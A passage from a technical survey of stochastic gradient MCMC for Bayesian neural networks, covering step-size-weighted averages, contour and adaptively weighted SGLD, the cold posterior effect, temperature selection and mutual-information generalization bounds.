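The weight of a network is the size of the step that leaves it.

They prove that this average converges to the posterior average with probability one, under two conditions. The step sizes must fall to zero while their sum grows without limit, which is weaker than Welling and Teh's requirement because the squares may also have an infinite sum. The posterior must also pull the chain back towards the centre. Formally, there must be a function V ≥ 1 that grows to infinity far from the origin, has bounded second derivatives, and satisfies

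$$\tfrac12\,\nabla V\cdot\nabla\ln p(\theta\mid D) \le -aV + c, \qquad \|\nabla V\|^2+\|\nabla\ln p(\theta\mid D)\|^2 \le C\,V$$

for some positive constants a, c and C. The moments of the minibatch noise need a similar bound.

Because V has bounded second derivatives, it grows at most quadratically, so the gradient of the log posterior grows at most linearly with distance. This excludes even the two-layer linear network, whose gradient grows cubically. Teh and colleagues also leave posteriors with several peaks outside the scope of their analysis.

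The convergence rate depends on how fast the steps shrink. The random fluctuations of the average are of order 1/√S_K, and its bias is of order Σε_t²/S_K. If ε_t falls as t^(−γ), the fluctuations shrink as K^(−(1−γ)/2) and the bias, for γ below 1/2, as K^(−γ). The two shrink at the same rate when γ = 1/3, so the error falls as K^(−1/3) and the mean squared error as K^(−2/3). (The paper's abstract gives K^(−1/3) for the mean squared error, but its theorem and simulations both give K^(−2/3).) The K^(−1/3) error rate is slower than the K^(−1/2) of ordinary Monte Carlo, which Teh and colleagues attribute to the shrinking steps, not to the minibatches.

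The rates were checked on a Gaussian mean with 100 observations and batches of 10, using exponents γ from 0.1 to 0.5. The measured error fell fastest near γ = 1/3, as predicted.

When the schedule depends only on the step number, equal weights also converge, because every late network has approximately the posterior distribution. At γ = 1/3, a short calculation shows that equal weights give the average 12.5% more variance than step-size weights but a quarter less bias, because they put relatively more weight on the later, smaller steps. With step-size weights, the first tenth of the run in Welling and Teh's million-update demonstration would carry 34% of the weight, so anyone who uses them has to discard the burn-in first.

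The case for weighting is stronger with cyclical schedules. Towards the end of each cycle the step size is close to zero, so the program saves many nearly identical networks, and an equal-weight average counts nearly the same position many times. If sampling covers the last three quarters of a cycle and the program saves networks at regular intervals, a third of them come from the last quarter, which accounts for 5% of the diffusion time.

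Weights are essential when the step size depends on the chain's position, as in the adaptive sampler of Rajpal and colleagues, because equal weights then give the wrong proportions however long the chain runs. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators* (2016) extends the weighted average to stochastic gradient samplers in general and notes that the step sizes don't have to decrease at every step.

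### Sampling the wrong distribution on purpose

Step-size weights don't help a chain that never leaves its first region. Importance sampling can help by running the chain on a different density ϖ that is easier to explore, then weighting each network by the ratio of the posterior density to ϖ.

Suppose the posterior puts probability 0.9 on one set of networks and 0.1 on another, and the altered density puts 0.5 on each. Out of 100 draws, 50 land in each set. The weights are proportional to 0.9/0.5 and 0.1/0.5, or equivalently to 0.9 and 0.1. The total weight is 50 × 0.9 = 45 in the first set and 50 × 0.1 = 5 in the second, so the weighted average gives the sets 90% and 10%, matching the posterior.

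Uneven weights reduce precision. If K independent draws of some quantity each have variance v, their weighted average has variance v·Σw²/(Σw)². Setting this equal to v divided by a number of equally weighted draws gives the effective sample size under weighting:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_s w_s\right)^2}{\sum_s w_s^2}.$$

Here the weights sum to 50 and their squares sum to 50 × 0.81 + 50 × 0.01 = 41, so the effective sample size is 2,500/41, or about 61 of 100. A milder alteration reduces the effective sample size less. If the altered density splits the draws 75 to 25, the weights are proportional to √0.9 and √0.1, and the effective sample size is about 89.

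A perfect sampler would therefore do better without the alteration, at least for quantities that behave similarly in both sets. The alteration helps only if it makes the chain cross between the sets often enough to make up for the 39 lost draws.

### Contour SGLD

The alteration needs a density flatter than the posterior that a program can construct without knowing where the peaks are. Deng, Lin and Liang (2020), in *A Contour Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics Algorithm for Simulations of Multi-modal Distributions*, build one from the energy U(θ), the negative log of the prior times the likelihood. As in replica exchange, the target is e^(−U/T).

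They divide the range of U into m bins of width Δu (the first and last are open-ended). Let pᵢ be the posterior probability of the networks whose energy lies in bin i, and let qᵢ be a running estimate of pᵢ. The chain samples the density

$$\varpi(\theta) \propto \frac{e^{-U(\theta)/T}}{\Psi(U(\theta))^{\zeta}},$$

where Ψ is a function built from the estimates and ζ > 0 sets how strongly to flatten. If Ψ simply equalled qᵢ throughout bin i, exact estimates with ζ = 1 would make every bin equally likely. Older samplers, which compare densities at two points, can use that step function. A Langevin update uses only the gradient, however, and a step function has zero gradient inside each bin, so the chain would behave like plain SGLD.

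Deng, Lin and Liang therefore let ln Ψ change linearly within bin i, from ln qᵢ₋₁ at its lower edge to ln qᵢ at its upper edge. The gradient of ln ϖ is then the ordinary gradient times a number that depends on the bin. Each iteration has three steps, written here with h = ε/2:

1. **Gradient and energy.** Draw a minibatch and compute the estimate ĝ of ∇U and the estimate Û of U. The energy estimate takes almost no extra work, because the program already computes the minibatch loss.
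2. **Move.** With J the bin that contains Û(θ_k), update

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - h\left[1+\zeta T\,\frac{\ln q_J-\ln q_{J-1}}{\Delta u}\right]\hat g(\theta_k) + \sqrt{2hT}\;\xi_k.$$

3. **Learn the masses.** With J now the bin that contains Û(θ_{k+1}), update every estimate by

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \omega_{k+1}\,q_J^{\,\zeta}\left(\mathbf 1[i=J]-q_i\right),$$

where ω is a slowly decreasing learning rate.

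In the lowest bin the program uses q₁ in place of the missing q₀, so the multiplier is 1 there.

Suppose the chain has been trapped near a local minimum for a long time. The estimate for the bin at the bottom of the trap grows relative to the estimate for the bin above it. If the upper bin's estimate is a tenth of the lower bin's, then with T = 1, Δu = 1 and ζ = 0.75, the multiplier in the upper bin is 1 − 0.75 × 2.30 = −0.73. The gradient step now pushes the weights uphill, towards energies the chain has rarely visited. Once the chain has spent time at higher energies, the difference between the estimates shrinks and the multiplier rises again.

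To undo the flattening, the user weights each saved network by q_J^ζ, with the value of q_J at the time of saving.

### Why the estimates settle at the true masses

The update for q contains the factor q_J^ζ for a reason. Under the flattened density with fixed estimates, the chain visits bin j with probability pⱼ/(qⱼ^ζ Z), where Z = Σ pⱼ/qⱼ^ζ. Multiplying by qⱼ^ζ cancels the flattening, so the expected change in qᵢ is

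$$\omega\,\frac{p_i-q_i}{Z}.$$

This is zero only when every estimate equals its true mass, for any ζ and any number of peaks in the posterior. In the two-bin example with ζ = 1, starting from q = (0.5, 0.5), Z is 2 and the first estimate rises by 0.2ω per step on average. It then rises more slowly until it reaches 0.9.

The fixed-point theorem of Deng, Lin and Liang adds the errors that this argument ignores. It assumes that U has a smooth gradient which points back towards the centre far from the origin, that the estimates stay above some positive floor, and that the variance of the gradient noise doesn't grow too fast. The expected squared distance between q and p after k steps is then of order

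$$\omega_k + h + \frac1m + \sigma_U^2,$$

where σ_U² is the largest variance of the minibatch energy estimate. The first term vanishes over time and the others are permanent at fixed settings.

A second theorem covers what the ensemble needs. For any bounded function f, the bias of the weighted average after k steps is of order

$$\frac{1}{kh} + \sqrt h + \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i} + \frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \sigma_U.$$

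The terms in the bias come from the starting point, the finite step, the error in the estimates while they are still being learned, the width of the bins, and the minibatch energies. Plain SGLD has a bias of order 1/(kh) + h, which is smaller apart from the constant hidden in 1/(kh). That constant depends on the time the chain needs to cross barriers, which flattening is meant to shorten. Deng, Lin and Liang acknowledge the larger bias and argue that faster exploration makes up for it.

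### What the 2020 experiments show

Contour SGLD does much better than plain SGLD on small problems with known answers. For a mixture of two Gaussians centred at −6 and 4, flattening with ζ = 0.75 cut the energy barrier from 12 to about 2. Over ten million steps, plain SGLD rarely got the mean right, while contour SGLD soon matched a chain that had the true masses from the start. On a two-dimensional density with nine important peaks, plain SGLD found only three. Replica exchange did much better but had trouble with a few corner peaks, and contour SGLD recovered the whole pattern after resampling by weight.

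Deng, Lin and Liang tested contour SGLD without momentum on four small regression data sets, averaging over 50 neural networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. It had the lowest error on all four, for example 3.98 against 4.12 for SGLD on the concrete data. The gains ranged from about half to slightly more than one standard deviation across ten runs, and they tuned T and ζ for each data set. When they added momentum, the contour version was worse than ordinary SGHMC on one of the four.

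The image experiments used only the momentum version, with a 20-layer residual network trained for 1,000 epochs in batches of 1,000. "Annealed" runs lower the step size during training and, for the samplers, also the temperature.

| Method | CIFAR-10, best single network | CIFAR-10, ensemble | CIFAR-100, best single network | CIFAR-100, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum gradient descent | 90.02% | 92.03% | 61.41% | 67.04% |
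| SGHMC | 90.01% | 91.98% | 61.46% | 66.43% |
| Contour SGHMC | 90.87% | 92.85% | 63.97% | 68.94% |
| Momentum gradient descent, annealed | 93.83% | 94.25% | 69.18% | 71.83% |
| SGHMC, annealed | 93.80% | 94.24% | 69.24% | 71.98% |
| Contour SGHMC, annealed | 94.06% | 94.33% | 70.18% | 72.67% |

With fixed settings, contour sampling improves on SGHMC on CIFAR-10 by 0.87 points for the ensemble and 0.86 for its best member. On CIFAR-100 both gains are 2.51 points. The similar gains suggest that the method found better networks and that neither the weights nor extra diversity added much. In the annealed runs, which give the best accuracy, the CIFAR-10 ensembles differ by about as much as repeated runs do.

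The settings also make it hard to read these results as posterior sampling. Deng, Lin and Liang used a temperature of 0.01 and bins 1,000 units wide on CIFAR-10, so with ζ = 1 the multiplier would differ from 1 by only 0.00001 times the log ratio of neighbouring estimates. To get any flattening, they set ζ to one million. This makes the factor q_J^ζ in the learning rule practically zero, which stops the estimates from changing, so they added a term to keep updating them. With ζ this large, if the estimates for two bins differ by 1%, their weights differ by a factor of about 10⁴³⁶⁵. A weighted average that applied these weights exactly would use networks from only one bin.

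### Chains that share their estimates

Deng, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting Contour Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, change two things. The first is the learning rule, where q_J replaces q_J^ζ:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + \omega_{k+1}\,\frac1P\sum_{c=1}^{P} q_{J_c}\left(\mathbf 1[i=J_c]-q_i\right).$$

The factor no longer cancels the flattening, so the estimates settle at a different point. Setting the expected change to zero gives qᵢ^ζ proportional to pᵢ. In the two-bin example with ζ = 2, the estimates settle at 0.75 and 0.25. Their squares have the same 9 to 1 ratio as the bin probabilities, so the weights q_J^ζ are still correct and the histogram is still flat.

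The new target is much easier to represent on a computer. A bin with mass e^(−10,000) is far too small for standard arithmetic to store, but with ζ = 10,000 the program only has to learn a value proportional to e^(−1). However, the convergence guarantee is weaker. The original rule converges from any starting estimates, while the new one is proven to converge only from estimates that are already close to the target. The suggested way to get these is a long preliminary run of SGLD.

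The second change, shown in the sum over c above, is to run P chains that learn one common set of estimates. Each chain sends the others only the number of its current bin. The shared estimates take about 4 kilobytes, compared with 40 megabytes for a network of 11 million weights. If ω falls as k^(−α), running P chains for k steps each reduces the variance of the estimates by a factor of about P^(1−α), relative to one chain that runs for Pk steps. With four chains and α = 0.75 this is a factor of 1.4, and with α = 1 there is no gain. Lower variance in the bin estimates doesn't by itself guarantee better predictions.

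On a simulated distribution with several peaks, five interacting chains matched the true distribution more closely than one contour chain that ran five times as long. On CIFAR-100, Deng, Liang and colleagues compared four interacting SGHMC chains with four runs of momentum gradient descent, at 500 epochs each. With a 32-layer network, the interacting chains reached 78.72% accuracy and a log loss of 0.741 per test image, compared with 78.41% and 0.750 for momentum gradient descent. The standard error of momentum gradient descent's accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points, so the gains are small and may not be real. A separate test on unfamiliar images showed no clear difference. Four contour chains that did not share estimates became unstable on the two larger networks, and the paper omits their results.

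### Adaptively weighted SGLD

The lecture slides *Adaptively Weighted Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Global Optimization in Deep Learning* (Liang, 2024) describe a variant that favours low energies instead of flattening the whole range. It replaces the mass of each bin with G(u), the posterior probability that the energy is at most u, so the estimates q now increase with energy. After each move to bin J, the update multiplies every estimate by 1 − γ, where γ is a small learning rate, then adds γq_J to those for bin J and above. The estimates settle at G^(1/ζ), so the chain samples in proportion to the posterior divided by G(U(θ)).

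The gradient multiplier becomes

$$1+\frac{\zeta}{\Delta u}\left(1-\frac{q_{J-1}}{q_J}\right),$$

which is never below 1, because q increases with energy. Unlike a contour chain, this one therefore never gets an uphill push. Liang's argument is that the stronger gradient keeps the chain near low energies even at a higher temperature, and that the higher temperature helps it over barriers. The main aim, as the title indicates, is to find the lowest minimum.

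Weights can still recover posterior averages. The weight q_J^ζ equals G, so a network at the 1st percentile of the posterior energy distribution gets a weight of 0.01. If the bins are fine and the lowest holds a thousandth of the posterior mass, a short integral gives an effective sample size of about a quarter of the number of saved networks. Liang states that the weighted averages converge with probability one, and that the chain's distribution approaches its altered target in Wasserstein distance at a rate slower than k^(−1/4).

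The number of steps the method needs depends on the number of bins. On a standard 20-dimensional test function with many local minima, it needed an average of 16,800 steps to find the global minimum with 10 bins and 7,100 with 1,000 bins, while plain SGLD needed 8,700. On another test function, it needed 4,300 steps with 10 bins, while SGLD needed 468,000.

In one of Liang's network tests, the Langevin version was trained on 4,435 satellite images and had a test error of 7.65%, compared with 9.00% for constant-step SGLD. That is 27 fewer mistakes on 2,000 test images. On CIFAR-100 with fixed settings, the momentum version's ensemble reached 70.46% accuracy, compared with 68.05% for SGHMC. The best single network improved by 3.5 points, more than the ensemble's 2.4. We can't use these results to rank adaptive weighting against contour sampling, because Liang's SGHMC baseline is 1.6 points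 higher than the one from 2020.

Few if any studies from 2025 or 2026 test this family on neural networks. Liang's slides date from November 2024, and Sommer, Diao and colleagues' 2026 results on CIFAR-10 cover cyclical SGLD, SGHMC and microcanonical sampling. It is an open question whether contour methods would improve a modern ensemble that starts from several trained networks.

### How weighting fails, and how to notice

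If a chain visits m bins equally often and saves K networks, the effective sample size is K/(m Σpᵢ²), where pᵢ is the posterior mass of bin i. When one bin holds nearly all of the posterior mass, the networks in that bin get nearly all of the weight, and the effective sample size is about K/m. With 200 bins, 1,000 saved networks then count as about five.

Large networks are probably in this situation. Near a peak where the posterior is roughly Gaussian in d weights, the energy exceeds its minimum by about Td/2, with a standard deviation of T√(d/2). For 270,000 weights at T = 0.01, the excess is about 1,350 and its standard deviation is under 4. With bins 1,000 units wide, that entire region would usually fall in one bin, and a sampler with a truly flat histogram would spend almost the whole run on networks that the posterior practically excludes.

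Users can check the weights by computing K_eff and the largest single share of the weight, using logarithms because the raw weights may underflow. A low K_eff reliably signals a problem, but a high K_eff doesn't rule one out. If all 100 draws in the two-bin example had landed in the first bin, the weights would be equal and K_eff would be 100, although a tenth of the posterior would be missing. The formula also treats the draws as independent. It also helps to count how many times the chain moved from the lowest bins to the highest and back, since a single round trip gives little information about the bins' relative masses.

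**The weights have to match the density that the chain sampled.** The estimated bin masses q don't have to be correct. Suppose q is (0.8, 0.2), the true masses are (0.9, 0.1) and ζ = 1. The chain then visits the bins in the proportions 0.9/0.8 to 0.1/0.2, or 69% to 31%, and weighting by 0.8 and 0.2 gives exactly 90% and 10%. If the user instead weights the same draws by the improved final estimates, 0.9 and 0.1, the second bin gets only 4.7%. A program should therefore store each network's weight when it saves the network.

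**The bins are badly chosen.** When bins are narrow, the difference in ln q between neighbouring bins, divided by Δu, is large and noisy, which causes big uphill jumps near a minimum. Wide bins make the correction crude. Deng, Lin and Liang recommend between 10 and 1,000 bins. Rerunning with half the bin width directly tests whether the bins are the problem.

Bins also group networks by energy, regardless of where they are in parameter space. In a mixture with one large and one small peak, a point on the slope of the large peak can have the same energy as the top of the small one, and flattening distorts the density at both. More seriously for ensembles, two regions with the same range of energies get the same weights, so the weights can't correct for a chain spending the wrong share of its time in each. Only repeated crossings between the regions can correct this, so R̂ on the predictions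 is still needed.

**Minibatch energies put networks in the wrong bins.** With the same data size and spread of losses as in the replica-exchange calculation, the error in U is about 158 for a batch of 1,000 and 500 for a batch of 100. If the bins are 1,000 wide and the mass falls tenfold from one bin to the next, the noise in the weights alone reduces the effective sample size by about 12% with the larger batch and 73% with the smaller one. This estimate treats the weight as a smooth function of the energy.

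Deng, Liang and colleagues reduce this noise by applying the control-variate method to the energy, with a reference network that they update periodically. For the final average, it is simpler to compute the full-data energy of every saved network before assigning its weight, which takes one pass through the training set per network. This doesn't correct the moves that the chain made while its bins were wrong, and only a larger batch or the control variate helps with those.

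## Choosing the temperature

Several of the image experiments described so far ran at posterior temperatures between 0.01 and 0.05, far below the T = 1 that Bayes' rule prescribes. People use these low temperatures because the resulting ensembles often predict better. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about why this happens. The answer matters in practice because some of the proposed causes can be addressed without lowering T.

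### What T does to the noise and the ensemble

With β = n/T, SGLD adds noise of variance 2ηT/n to every weight at each step. In the worked example, with n = 50,000 and η = 0.01, the gradient moves the weight by 0.0002. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.00063 at T = 1 and 0.000063 at T = 0.01. At T = 0 there is no noise, and the update is ordinary minibatch gradient descent.

Ensemble members get closer together as the temperature T falls. Near a quadratic minimum, the width of the posterior is proportional to √T, so draws at T = 0.01 are a tenth as far apart as draws at T = 1. As T approaches 0, the exact posterior concentrates on the deepest minima. Real chains rarely travel between minima, so chains with separate initializations settle at separate low-loss solutions. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) therefore describes the limit as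 a deep ensemble. In the same limit, a single chain with a small constant step gives practically one network.

Minibatch noise does not shrink with T. In the Gaussian-mean model, where α is the ratio of minibatch noise to injected noise at T = 1, the chain's variance becomes

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{T+\alpha}{1-\varepsilon n/4}.$$

With α = 1, lowering T from 1 to 0.01 only halves the variance, instead of cutting it a hundredfold, because the minibatch noise does not shrink with T. Keeping minibatch noise at a tenth of the injected noise requires a step size 100 times smaller at T = 0.01 than at T = 1. Few published runs reduce the step size this much, so the T reported in a paper is often just the value set in the code, not the temperature of the sampled distribution.

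The distribution sampled at temperature T also depends on the code. Lowering the noise while leaving the weight decay at 1/(nσ²) raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power 1/T. To sample from the Gibbs posterior with a fixed prior, the code must also multiply the weight decay by T.

### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues sampled a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a preconditioned, cyclical version of SGHMC. They ran it for 1,500 epochs with data augmentation and saved one network per 50-epoch cycle, for 27 in total. At T = 1 the ensemble reached about 88% accuracy, while a single network from ordinary training reached 92.2%. Accuracy and log loss both improved markedly once T fell below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the ensemble beat the single network. For a different type of network on IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and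 0.2.

If the prior and the likelihood described how the data arose, sampling from the Bayesian posterior (T = 1) would give the best predictions on average. Better predictions at a lower T therefore mean something is wrong with the sampler, the likelihood or the prior.

Wenzel and colleagues examined the sampler first. On small synthetic problems, it agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), and both did best at T = 1. Outside these problems, temperatures below 1 remained best at every batch size from 32 to 256. Extrapolating to an infinitely large ensemble at T = 1 lowered the log loss only from about 0.36 to 0.34, still worse than the cold ensembles. They also compared the sampler's velocities with the known distribution of those velocities. With preconditioning and cyclical steps, 98.9% of the statistics fell inside their 99% intervals, against 67.6% without either. This is good evidence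 that the chain followed its dynamics accurately, but not that it visited every region.

### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo reference

A year later, Izmailov and colleagues ran full-batch HMC at T = 1 on nearly the same network, without data augmentation. They drew 240 networks from each of three chains. On IMDB they tried six temperatures from 0.03 to 10, and T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log loss.

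They did not run that sweep on CIFAR-10. To find out what had caused the effect there, they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code at two temperatures, with and without data augmentation. They also varied the normalization layers, because batch normalization, unlike filter response normalization, makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch.

| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 | Log loss, T = 1 | Log loss, T = 0.1 |
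|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Filter response | yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | no | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | no | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling improved results with data augmentation and worsened them without it. Wenzel and colleagues had run a similar test without augmentation or batch normalization and called the result slightly inconclusive. Their best accuracy was 87.8% at T = 0.02, against 87.1% at T = 1, and the log losses were equal. The two groups' accuracies at T = 1 differ by almost three points, far more than the 0.7-point gap between those two temperatures. For someone who only wants accurate predictions, augmentation with a cold posterior (top row) beat every other combination.

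Izmailov and colleagues also measured how closely methods that need less compute reproduce the HMC predictions. Agreement is the share of test images on which two methods choose the same class. Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between their class probabilities, averaged over images. The last column gives accuracy on a version of the test set with blur, noise and other corruptions.

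| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |

SGLD matched HMC's accuracy, but its predictions were about as far from HMC's as those of the 50-network deep ensemble. SGLD was much more robust to corrupted inputs than HMC, which Izmailov and colleagues suggest may be a sign that SGLD approximates the posterior poorly. Low temperatures seem to help with corrupted inputs for a similar reason. On MNIST digits with heavy added noise, single HMC networks at T = 1 classified about 20% correctly, compared with nearly 60% for ordinary training. At T = 0.001, HMC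 did about as well as ordinary training.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) finds that the three HMC chains differ in accuracy by up to 8% on some image corruptions. The chains had therefore not all reached the same distribution over predictions, so part of the distance in the table may come from error in the HMC reference.

### Is the likelihood too soft?

The standard classification likelihood has no setting for how reliable the labels are. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, show what it implies by default. Suppose the prior treats all class probabilities for an image as equally likely. After one observed label and with C classes, the expected probability of that label is 2/(C + 1), or 18% for ten classes. At temperature T the formula becomes

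$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T},$$

which is 92% for ten classes at T = 0.01. Real network priors aren't uniform in this sense, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the labels in CIFAR-10 are almost all correct, and a model that expects noisy labels will underfit them.

Augmentation softens the likelihood further. If each training step sees a random one of K altered copies of an image, the average gradient is that of

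$$\prod_{j=1}^{K} p(y \mid t_j(x), \theta)^{1/K},$$

where t_j(x) is the j-th copy. Relative to a data set that contains all the copies, this is a posterior at temperature K, and setting T = 1/K undoes the softening. Wenzel and colleagues' flips and four-pixel shifts give 2 × 81 = 162 copies, so the argument could justify a T of about 0.006. That is the extreme case, because it treats the copies as independent evidence. If all of them were identical, the factor 1/K would be exactly right and there would be nothing to undo.

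Kapoor and colleagues tested the idea using cyclical SGLD and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. With the standard likelihood, T = 0.001 was best. They then built into the model the assumption that predictions on the training images are confident, and accuracy hardly varied with temperature. This experiment is the most direct evidence about SGLD itself. Marek and colleagues later objected that its numerical approximation amounts to a prior combined with a quadratic likelihood, and that neither part alone matches a cold posterior.

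Laurence Aitchison argued in 2020 that the likelihood should instead account for how the dataset was curated. Curators keep an image only if several labellers agree on its label, so with H labellers the correct likelihood is the usual one raised to the power H, which resembles setting T = 1/H. However, the HMC runs used the same curated images and did well at T = 1.

Data augmentation can't fully explain the cold posterior effect. Kapoor and colleagues report that Nabarro and co-workers still found the effect after averaging the network's outputs over augmented copies, which gives a valid likelihood. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with curation alone, augmentation alone, and the prior alone.

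### Is the prior at fault?

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior was the reason networks predicted better when sampled at temperatures below 1. Networks drawn from a standard Gaussian prior tended to predict the same few classes for every image, and the benefit of lower temperatures grew with network size. But changing the prior's variance did not remove that benefit. Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC's results depended little on the prior's variance, and that three prior families gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on IMDB.

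Marek and colleagues explain why rescaling the prior has so little effect. They varied the scale of a Gaussian prior and measured the average confidence of prior and posterior networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. The scale determined the confidence of the prior networks but had almost no effect on the posterior networks, which stayed unconfident at T = 1. With a cold posterior, the posterior networks could reach 99% confidence even when the prior networks had 10%, the lowest possible.

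The DirClip prior is a prior on the network's predictions. It favours networks that give some classes a probability near zero on the training images, with a floor that keeps the density finite. At T = 1 and with data augmentation, it raised training accuracy from 88% to 99% and test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, close to a cold posterior. But it is hard to sample, because it pushes each prediction towards whichever class already has the highest probability, even if that class is wrong. The stronger versions therefore worked only when the chain started from a network that already classified every training image correctly.

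A second prior in the same paper suggests that the argument about T = 1 is partly about terminology. It multiplies the standard likelihood by the network's highest class probability raised to the power 1/T − 1. When the network classifies a training image correctly, the highest probability is that of the true label, so the product is exactly the cold likelihood. For networks that fit the training set, a posterior with T below 1 can therefore be the same distribution as a posterior at T = 1 with a prior that favors confident predictions. Marek and colleagues concede that the cold posterior is much easier to sample and remains the practical choice.

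These explanations all involve underfitting. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) proves that a cold posterior effect can occur only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits.

### Is approximate inference at fault?

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the sampler may be partly responsible for the gains from lowering T. Large steps and minibatch noise both spread SGLD's samples too widely, so a run at a nominal T = 1 may effectively sample at a higher temperature, and lowering T compensates. When they reran the IMDB experiment with the published code and default settings, accuracy at T = 1 was 85.5%, compared with the 81% that Wenzel and colleagues had reported, so at least some of the original gap between T = 1 and lower temperatures came from the settings.

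Cheng and colleagues compared variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior; the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around one trained network; and particle methods, which train several networks while pushing them apart. They used Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷ and no data augmentation. They did not test SGLD.

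The cold posterior effect depended on the approximation method and hardly at all on the prior family. It was strong for variational inference, less consistent for the Laplace approximation, and small for the particle methods. Such a strong effect without augmentation shows that a poor approximation can produce one. These results don't show how much a poor approximation contributes to the effect for SGLD, and heavy-tailed priors have helped stochastic gradient samplers in earlier work. Cheng and colleagues also kept the priors' scales fixed and tuned the other settings for validation accuracy, which may not suit the log loss.

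Sommer and Rügamer conclude that much of the cold posterior effect comes from data augmentation and the classification likelihood rather than from a flawed target distribution. The CIFAR-10 evidence fits that conclusion, but it does not show that augmentation and the likelihood explain the whole effect.

### Choosing T on validation data

Cheng and colleagues advise users to pick the inference method first, tune the temperature on validation data second, and leave the prior family until last. Temperature need not be extremely low to be useful, and Zambon and colleagues got their best generalization at intermediate values. For SGLD, the following procedure takes account of the problems above:

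1. Set aside validation data, for example 5,000 of 50,000 training images, and keep them out of both the initial training and the sampling.
2. Fix the augmentation, batch size, step size and weight decay rule. The best T depends on all of them, so a value from another paper is only a starting point.
3. Run chains at T = 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.03, 0.01, 0.003 and 0.001, and once with no injected noise. Start every run from the same trained networks and save the same number of samples.
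4. Compare the log loss of the averaged predictions, not the accuracy of single members. Cooling usually improves each member while making them more alike, and only the ensemble's score reflects both changes.
5. If several temperatures score about the same, take the highest. If the score hardly changes below some T, minibatch noise has probably taken over, and a smaller step will show whether colder sampling really helps.

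If users expect corrupted or unfamiliar inputs, the validation set should contain some, because the best T for them may be lower.

The validation images used to choose the temperature also give a bound on the chosen ensemble's true error rate. With eight candidate temperatures and 5,000 validation images, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the temperatures imply that, with 95% probability, the true error rate is at most 2.3 percentage points above the validation error. Holding out these images leaves 5,000 fewer for training.

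### What cooling does to the bounds

Low temperatures are a much bigger problem for bounds that use only the training set. For a Gibbs posterior with a fixed prior, a small increase in β that lowers the average training loss by δ raises the KL divergence from the prior by βδ. With 50,000 examples, reducing the average log loss by 0.001 adds 50 to the KL divergence near T = 1 and 5,000 near T = 0.01. In the PAC-Bayes bound from the first section, a KL divergence of 5,000 alone allows a gap of 22 percentage points between training and test error.

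*Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) derives a bound that depends explicitly on the temperature T, for linear approximations of neural networks. Most bounds for SGLD also depend on the temperature, growing with β/n = 1/T. These guarantees are therefore weakest at low temperatures, where the samples fit the data best and often predict best.

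## Generalization bounds that add up along the training path

The density of SGLD's final weights is unknown, so the KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes bound cannot be computed. A single step is much easier to analyze because, given the current weights and the minibatch, the next weights are Gaussian with a known mean and variance. Most generalization theory for SGLD bounds the effect of the data on each step and adds up these bounds.

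### Mutual information and the gap

Suppose a training algorithm takes the training set D, uses some random numbers, and outputs A, which may be one network or a whole ensemble. The mutual information between D and A is

$$I(D;A) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(A\mid D)\,\|\,P(A)\big)\big],$$

where P(A | D) is the distribution of the output for one training set and P(A) is the average of that distribution over all the training sets that could have been drawn. It measures how much the output reveals about the data, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the algorithm ignores the data, the two distributions coincide and I is zero. If it picks the best of a million networks that were fixed in advance, I is at most ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats.

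Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for a loss between 0 and 1

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R(A) - r(A)]\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{I(D;A)}{2n}}.$$

With 50,000 examples, picking the best of a million fixed networks therefore gives an expected gap of at most 1.2 percentage points.

The proof resembles that of the PAC-Bayes bound. The identity of Donsker and Varadhan replaces the true joint distribution of D and A with one in which they are independent, and this costs I nats. An output that is independent of the data has no gap on average, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its gap fluctuates. For any λ > 0 this gives

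$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R(A)-r(A)] \le I(D;A) + \frac{\lambda^2}{8n},$$

and λ = √(8nI) gives the theorem. The role of the prior falls to P(A), which is the best possible prior on average but depends on the unknown data distribution.

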